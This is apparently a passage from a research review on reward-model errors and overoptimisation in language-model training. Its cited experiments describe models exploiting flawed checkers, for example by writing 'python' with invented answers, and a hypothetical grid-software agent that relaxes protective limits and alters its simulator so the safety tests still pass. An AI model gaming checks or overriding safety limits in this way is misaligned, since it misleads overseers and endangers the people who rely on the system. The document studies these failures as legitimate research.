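Zhao and colleagues measure the problem with a coverage coefficient, D². This is the largest possible squared error on any response, relative to the average squared error over the reference policy's responses. The data their guarantee requires from the reference policy grows in proportion to D²/τ², so poor coverage adds more to the requirement when the KL penalty is weak. Their algorithm trains an intermediate policy on the first reward estimate, collects ratings of that policy's responses, and refits the reward to all the data. In a simulation with five possible responses, this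 led to a much smaller loss than collecting the same amount of data from the reference policy alone.

Errors on high-scoring responses do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several ways a proxy could misrank responses and calculates how often the resulting policy's responses would beat the reference policy's. If the proxy misranks the best responses, this win rate may look acceptable at a low KL divergence but collapses at a higher one. A proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly and misranks the rest soon comes close to the best attainable win rate.

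*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by tracking how training changes the probability of each response. A wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the average score at the start of training, because training will not make that response more likely. The error does matter if the response is actually one of the best, and the reasoning can fail if the response shares many features with high-scoring ones. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do.

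Aminian and colleagues measure reward error in a way that gives large errors more weight as selection becomes stricter, until in the limit only the largest error counts. This favours a softer version of best-of-N selection, which draws one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be drawn. When the proxy is inaccurate, their guarantee for this version can be better than the one for always taking the top response. In the Gaussian model, softening the choice would only reduce the true reward, so the benefit depends on errors more damaging than those in that model.

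### Very large outcome spaces

In the Gaussian model, a response chosen purely because of its error does no harm, since its true reward is average. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a setting where such a choice is disastrous. There, a highly capable agent can bring about a vast number of outcomes, nearly all of them close to worthless. An incompetent agent, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, is fairly safe by comparison because it changes very little.

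Their agent understands its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is itself no higher than the best result possible without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about those preferences:

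(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. V† is the safety threshold, and q is close to the average true reward from competently pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's preferences. The KL term compares two coin flips with probabilities V† and q of heads, and roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because any particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

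Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of everything that happens to a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on these numbers. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, V† were 0.5 and p were one in a million, the bound would be about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Many preference datasets are larger than that, but the bound is only a minimum, so half a megabyte might not be enough.

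The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise from the examples they have seen. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that the required information can remain enormous, because the outcomes in a group may all be unattainable together. But the second theorem still assumes that the groups' values are independent, so it leaves out the broader patterns that a reward model could learn.

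Limiting the agent's optimisation can avoid the catastrophe. In a version with finitely many policies and outcomes, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available without any information. For any information limit above zero bits, some proxy within that limit does better than these uninformed policies when combined with a strong enough penalty. This result, called Goldilocks' law, implies the same rise and fall as overoptimisation, but it does not specify which proxy or how strong a penalty a developer should use.

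Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both actions after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

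### Persistent error and fresh noise

All the calculations above assume persistent error, where a response gets the same wrong score every time. If a reward model instead added fresh noise, a new random error at each scoring, a response's average score would approach its true reward, and no policy could raise its expected score by seeking out errors. In the Gaussian example, the standard error of the average over 10,000 scorings would be only 0.014. Fresh noise slows training but does not change which policy is best.

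One example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether answers are correct. Suppose the program accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. Correct answers then earn the reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that such errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the two error rates, here 0.7. The policy still learns in the right direction as long as the two rates add up to less than one.

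If the program instead accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain keyword, the policy can learn to use the keyword. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with systematic errors like this. Depending on the type of error, training took longer, stopped improving too early or collapsed. A checker's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict how the checker will affect training.

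Estimation error in a reward model comes from chance, because it depends on which comparisons developers happened to collect and how people happened to answer. Once developers freeze the reward model, the error is fixed. Similarly, an investor's estimates from 120 months of past returns contain a fixed error from the luck of those months. Holding the portfolio for longer does not average out this error, though it does average out the new noise in each month's returns.

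In a single round of best-of-N selection, fresh noise and persistent error are equally harmful. With either, the winner among 19 responses in the Gaussian example has an average score of 3.24 and an average true reward of 1.05. Scoring the winner again distinguishes them, because the second score averages 1.05 if the error is fresh noise and 3.24 if it is persistent. A second reward model trained on separate data can reveal the part of a persistent error that the two models do not share.

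A persistent error in the learned reward matters more in training when it follows a recognisable feature, such as length or a confident tone. It then shifts the reward for thousands of different responses in the same direction, and the policy can learn to produce that feature in all of them. An error tied to one particular wording has little chance to build up, because a language model rarely writes exactly the same long response twice.

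## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To test these predictions, researchers need the true reward of every response that training selects. Collecting human judgements on that scale would cost too much, so they use substitutes that a computer can calculate. Some experiments use the scores of a large reward model. Others use tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check each answer exactly.

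### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model has the same role as the known true parameters in the portfolio simulations.

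The labels contain no random mistakes, but the proxies still have two kinds of error. The first is estimation error, which arises because the proxies learn from a limited number of comparisons. The second is misspecification, because a proxy with 3 million parameters probably cannot reproduce the scores of a model with 6 billion, however much data it has. Changing the amount of data while keeping the proxy's size fixed helps to separate the two.

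The main limit of the design is that a gold model's scores can differ from human judgements. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was slightly above that of "A sponge", which most people would surely prefer.

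The setup therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. It may be easier to train a proxy to imitate a gold model of the same design than to imitate people, in which case the experiments would understate the problem.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

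Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They set the average gold reward to zero at the start and found that it then followed one curve for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly speaking, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain.

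The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward reaches its peak of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, compared with four times for best-of-N.

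Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which makes it more credible than a formula chosen after seeing all the results.

The proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened as optimisation continued. The Gaussian model predicts this widening, but it also predicts that the true reward will keep rising in proportion to d, whereas the gold reward eventually fell. Gao and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed rewards and independent normal errors, choosing higher proxy scores can only raise the gold reward. The fall therefore supports the prediction that overoptimisation requires some other kind of error.

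They suggest that ordinary noise explains why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, and that β reflects inaccurate scores for responses unlike those in the training data. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and β fell steadily as the proxies grew. If so, larger proxies are better mainly because they are more reliable on unfamiliar responses. This is only an interpretation of the curves, because the experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

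As predicted, training a proxy with 12 million parameters on more comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, because extra training could not supply the information that the small datasets lacked.

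Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This suggests that the reward model matters more than the size of the policy, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

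Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given KL divergence, which agrees with the earlier calculation that shrinkage does not help a developer with a fixed KL budget. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

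### DPO without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, and in IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to ones written by people.

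This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. With weak penalties, it peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

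These results support the earlier inference that DPO amplifies estimation error, but the evidence is less direct than in the gold-model experiments. People labelled the training data and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the fall could come from differences between human preferences and GPT-4's.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that never appear in the data. Suppose one person prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with response C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between their new probabilities. A policy that gives A and B 1% each and C 98% therefore fits the data as well as one that gives A and B 50% each. In a small simulation with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

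An investor with more assets than observations faces a similar problem, because the data leave some combinations of assets undetermined. Two-stage RLHF also has no data on response C, but the KL penalty in its second stage still discourages a policy that gives C a probability of 98%. The paper's experiments do not test this comparison, which is inferred from the two objectives.

### How much optimisation the data can support

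Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on both the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K.

In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response has a probability p of being relevant. The developer collects M comparisons without knowing which responses future prompts will need. The policy can then move up to K nats from a reference policy that uses no information about rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

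σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The first part of the limit, σ√(2K), is the gain from a perfect reward model in the Gaussian calculation. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM will be relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses. The logarithm appears because the expected maximum of n independent normal variables grows roughly as √(log n), which is also why the limit on disappointment in the optimizer's curse, √(2 log N), has the same form.

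Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. From as many of the relevant responses as its KL budget allows, the policy then chooses the one that won the most comparisons. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. This remains true with noisy labels, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

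If one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the data set a limit of 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

The formula implies that K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation without increasing the attainable gain. Ten times as much data justifies at most an extra 2.3 nats. In best-of-N selection, where K is about log N − 1, this would mean drawing up to ten times as many responses.

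The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, a response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the data. These scores already include the ideal amount of shrinkage, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and further optimisation never lowers the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the proxy shrinks the scores of unfamiliar responses too little. The theory also assumes that rewards are independent, as does the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, and so leaves out generalisation.

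### Testing the logarithmic rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them with best-of-N, for N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). They also tried exponential tilting, which weights each response by e^(score/τ) and so approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all amounts of optimisation.

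Some runs used exact labels. In others, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. They drew these labels once and kept them fixed, so the mistakes caused persistent errors in the proxies.

The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each formula explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy size | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M |
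|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The √log M formula fitted far better than √M or M in every setting. With exact labels, it also fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

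The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they are almost the same curve over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in √log M accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in log M. The results are therefore good evidence that the peak reward grows very slowly as data increases, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues did not compare their formula with curves that level off completely, as the gain in the Gaussian model does when the reward error approaches zero.

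These results support the prediction that more data raises the true gain, even when a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. They test the recommended KL budget less directly, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the amount of optimisation at which it occurs. The experiments also select from responses that the reference policy already produced, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to write responses that would almost never appear in such a sample. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and real human preferences to future work.

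### Why equally accurate reward models give different results

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. In the Gaussian model, optimising against any two reward models with the same accuracy would achieve the same gain. The reward model in the earlier example, with an s² of 1 and an e² of 2.08, would pick the better of two random responses 69% of the time, and optimising against it would achieve 57% of the gain from a perfect reward model.

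Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts results in practice. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they took the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy and divided it by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself.

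The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. In a straight-line fit, accuracy would therefore explain about 57% of the variation for best-of-N and 41% for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results and different amounts of overoptimisation. This contradicts the Gaussian model, in which errors are equally common among good and bad responses.

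Where the errors occur seems to explain part of the difference. The most informative test comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-N, but between very good and middling ones for reinforcement learning, which optimises harder. This agrees with the theoretical result that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. Accuracy also became a better predictor when Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on more responses to each prompt, even with the same labelling budget.

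Some of the gold models in this design had learned from deliberately corrupted labels, so their scores may not resemble human preferences. But Rafailov and colleagues found an even weaker relationship using labels from people. The accuracy of the rewards implied by DPO and SLiC policies had little or no correlation with the policies' win rates. The correlation for IPO was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures.

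Wen and colleagues' results also bear on the prediction that re-estimating the reward would change the behaviour that training selects. The results show that different versions of the labels can lead to policies of different quality. But Wen and colleagues did not measure how far apart the policies were, or retrain equally accurate reward models on fresh data, so the prediction remains largely untested.

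### Random errors in automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows a cleaner comparison of fresh noise and persistent error. Researchers can corrupt an accurate checker's output in a chosen way during training, then evaluate the trained model with the original checker.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. For each problem, the model wrote a group of programs, and the training algorithm compared each program's reward with the group's average. With a set probability, Plesner and colleagues inverted every test result for the group. They redrew these errors each time a problem came up.

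With error rates of up to 20%, the model's average score on new problems was within one percentage point of the score after training without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Inverting all of a group's results exactly reverses what the model learns from that group, so when 40% of groups are inverted, the average learning signal falls to a fifth of its normal strength. Errors made separately on each program's result were more harmful. In a couple of runs, a 10% rate of such errors reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

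*Checking the Checkers* reviews several experiments in which models tolerated random reward errors, but only up to a point. In one, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted. In another experiment, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

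Some of these losses may be permanent. If random errors halve the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers while the strength of the KL penalty, τ, stays the same, the best policy is the one a correct checker would produce with twice the penalty, so longer training would not remove the loss. The earlier conclusion that fresh noise leaves the best policy unchanged therefore holds when errors average zero for every response, but not when a checker flips rewards and training uses a KL penalty.

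### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares random and systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each of two models answered correctly after 500 training steps with different checkers.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
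| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 13.5 points, while persistent errors that overrated wrong answers reduced it by 16 to 91 points. This gap strongly supports the distinction between fresh noise and persistent error.

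Persistent errors did little damage when they underrated good answers. A checker that rejected a common way of formatting formulas hardly affected the final result, because the models learned to use a different format. When another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

The two trigger words had different effects because they tended to appear in different kinds of response. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to work through the sum normally. The model still learned some arithmetic, but training put little pressure on it to improve once nearly every response earned the reward. Responses containing "python" tended to give code followed by an invented result, so rewarding the word taught the model to make up answers.

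A flaw in the checker matters only if the model comes across it during training. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw did it no harm. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. Results got worse, especially for OLMo, even though the checker made fewer errors at the start.

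The most direct test combined the two kinds of error by making the "python" flaw work only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model did not exploit the flaw, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. This is probably because a wrong answer with the trigger word earned the full reward only some of the time, while a correct answer always earned it, so answering correctly was still the better strategy for a model that could learn to do it reliably.

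The researchers designed these errors, but *Checking the Checkers* describes similar failures with real language-model judges. One judge tended to accept responses that began with stock phrases, and after a model was trained against it, 94.26% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

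Other persistent errors are hard for a model to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the flaws in an existing set of programming tests, which wrongly accept some programs on particular tasks. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment with similarly flawed tests, in which the flaws inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps of training, presumably because a model can't reuse a flaw in one problem's tests on other problems.

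Wrong reference answers can still do harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines reference answers that include a model's own mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such mistakes reduced average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were corrupted and by 9.8 points when all were.

### When random rewards improve a model

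Completely corrupting the answer key reduced performance surprisingly little, so it is unclear how much these models learn from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards.

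*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that another model, OLMo-2, improved its accuracy on real maths problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training in which coin tosses decided the rewards. The training inputs were strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The outcome was very different without the instruction, which suggests that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had.

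One explanation is that training can make a model more consistent without teaching it which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards, combined with a common limit on the size of each update, mainly change how varied a model's responses are. Less variety can raise accuracy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, making the untrained Qwen3-1.7B choose its words less randomly raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Another explanation is that some models had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

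An improvement under noisy rewards is therefore not enough to show that a model learned from the accurate part of the signal. Researchers also need to train the model with rewards that contain no information. The experiment that inverted the rewards for 40% of questions passes this check, because the model did not learn when 50% were inverted, which makes the rewards uninformative.

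## Tests of remedies for errors in reward models

Developers can respond to errors in a reward model by making the reward more accurate or by limiting how far training moves the policy. Most of these methods have a counterpart in portfolio optimisation. The counterparts given below are inferred from how the methods work.

| Remedy in reward training | Portfolio counterpart |
|---|---|
| Averaging the scores of several reward models | Averaging several forecasts before optimising |
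| Averaging several trained policies | Michaud's resampling |
| Lowering the scores of uncertain responses | Robust optimisation |
| KL penalties, early stopping, moving back towards the reference policy | Shrinking the portfolio towards cash |
| Collecting new labels where the policy now goes, or reweighting old ones | Usually none |

### Averaging rewards or averaging policies

Michaud's resampling optimises a portfolio for each simulated set of inputs and then averages the portfolios. A reward ensemble reverses the order, averaging the scores of several reward models and then training one policy on the result.

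Averaging the estimates and then optimising gives the same portfolio as optimising on each estimate and then averaging the results if the investor knows the covariance matrix Σ and faces no constraints, because the portfolio weights are then a linear function of the estimated returns. The order matters for a language model because the best KL-penalised policy depends exponentially on the reward. Suppose one reward model scores responses A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 3. B has the highest average score, so strong optimisation against the average produces B. Strongly optimising a separate policy against each reward model, then picking one of the two policies at random for each prompt, produces A half the time and C half the time.

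An investor who averages two portfolios holds both at once, so gains on one can offset losses on the other. A user receives only one response, so the true reward of a random mixture of policies is the average of the separate policies' true rewards. The mixture's KL divergence from the reference policy is lower than the average of the separate policies' divergences, so mixing helps if that divergence is harmful in itself.

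In the Gaussian model, averaging the rewards is at least as good as mixing the policies. In the earlier example of five reward models with independent errors, a policy trained on one model gains 1.14 in true reward at a divergence of 2 nats. A policy trained on the average of the five, with the same penalty strength, gains the same amount at a divergence of only 0.92 nats. A random mixture of the five policies trained on the individual models also gains 1.14, at a divergence between 0.92 and 2 nats.

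Developers who combine policies usually average the networks' parameters. If training has changed the parameters only slightly, this roughly averages the policies' log-probabilities, which gives the policy for the average reward. Parameter averaging may therefore behave more like a reward ensemble than a random mixture of policies.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) averages the parameters of policies trained on different rewards, which makes it the closest counterpart to Michaud's procedure. It argues that averaging reduces reward misspecification, but averaging can reduce only the errors that differ between the rewards.

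Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, tested parameter averaging on Gemma 7B, a Google language model. They trained two policies independently, merged them, moved the result part of the way back towards the starting policy, and repeated the process from there. They compared each policy's answers with those of the language model Mixtral. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than Mixtral's, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, with negative scores for worse answers. A policy from a single training run averaged 0.07. The merged policy averaged 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, and then stopped improving.

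These gains are modest, and some may come from the extra training. The experiment also differs from Michaud's method because every policy learned from the same reward model, so merging could remove random differences between training runs but not the errors in the reward. For most of its other results, *WARP* measures success with the same reward model that guided training. That model was the largest available, so the researchers had no stronger one to evaluate the policies with.

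### Ensembles of reward models

An early test of reward ensembles used the gold-model design described earlier. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained sets of five proxies on labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five scores

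The researchers used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were exact, and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels included, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by its lowest score or variance-penalised mean did not.

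The five proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters of the final layer and the order of the data. They all learned from the same data, including its wrong labels. This is probably why the mean was not enough, since averaging cannot remove a mistake that every proxy has learned.

Large ensembles take a lot of compute because every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less because the members share most of their parameters. It cites a comparison in which members that differed by small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer.

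Another way to save computation is to average the reward models' parameters into a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this in *WARM* with reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model supplied the preference labels and also judged the final summaries. In 79.4% of comparisons, it preferred summaries from a policy trained on the averaged reward model to those from a policy trained on an individual reward model. Because the same model supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the test could not reveal errors in that model's preferences.

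Merging two reward models by averaging their parameters also worked better than averaging their scores. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the merged model had memorised fewer of them. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². Merging therefore gives a feature that 90% of runs learn about 20 times the weight of one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times when the scores are averaged.

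The same formula implies that merging does not reduce a mistake that every run learns, since p² is 1 when p is 1. In the experiments, overoptimisation started later with merged reward models but still occurred. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but did not raise the peak.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again varying the seed. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

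Despite their similar accuracies, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 responses. This supports the prediction that re-estimating a reward changes the behaviour that training selects, although Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seeds, not the preference data.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-N selection, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single reward model. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same data. A second evaluation, using a separate language model, showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first had.

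Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the training data for a chatbot, lists made up about 8% of both the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the summary task, training on the ensemble's score doubled the length of the summaries, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones.

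The contrast with Coste and colleagues' more positive results may come partly from how the responses were judged. If a gold model gave higher scores to lists, a policy that wrote more of them would appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked directly for strange patterns in the responses.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent reward models an ensemble is worth. If J reward models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the number is

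J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five reward models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and adding more models at the same correlation could never raise that number above 2. In an experiment with real evaluators, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement among the models does not measure the error they share. If all five score a response at 3, its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every model too high by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. The outside measure also contains errors, so they propose using two measures whose errors are unrelated. This may be hard to arrange. The rankings from two held-out evaluators had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

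Resampling cannot remove a shared error either. Suppose people chose the longer response in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, although length adds nothing to quality. If a developer drew new sets of 10,000 from these data, the share favouring the longer response would typically vary by only half a percentage point. Every reward model trained on one of these sets would learn to favour length, and their agreement would look like certainty. Scherer made the same objection to Michaud's simulated return histories.

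*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reaches the same conclusion as the ensemble grows very large. If the members' errors average out to zero, the trained policy approaches the one the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the best one for the biased average reward.

### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Pessimistic methods lower a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. The simplest version uses a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated reward minus a multiple of its standard error. Suppose an ordinary response has a true reward of 1, an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, while an unusual response has a true reward of 0, an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 3. Maximising the estimated reward selects the unusual response. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate gives 0.9 for the ordinary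 response and 0 for the unusual one, so the pessimistic method selects the ordinary response.

If every response is equally uncertain, as in the Gaussian model, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Robust portfolio optimisation has a similar limitation when the penalty is the same for every candidate portfolio.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a form of robust optimisation in which the ensemble's reward models are the set of plausible rewards. But this method uses the worst case for each response separately, whereas a robust investor uses the worst case for the whole portfolio. The method therefore ignores the benefit of spreading risk across responses. In the example with responses A, B and C, the lowest scores for A and C are both zero, so a policy that produces each of them half the time scores zero, even though both reward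 models give that policy an average of 1.5.

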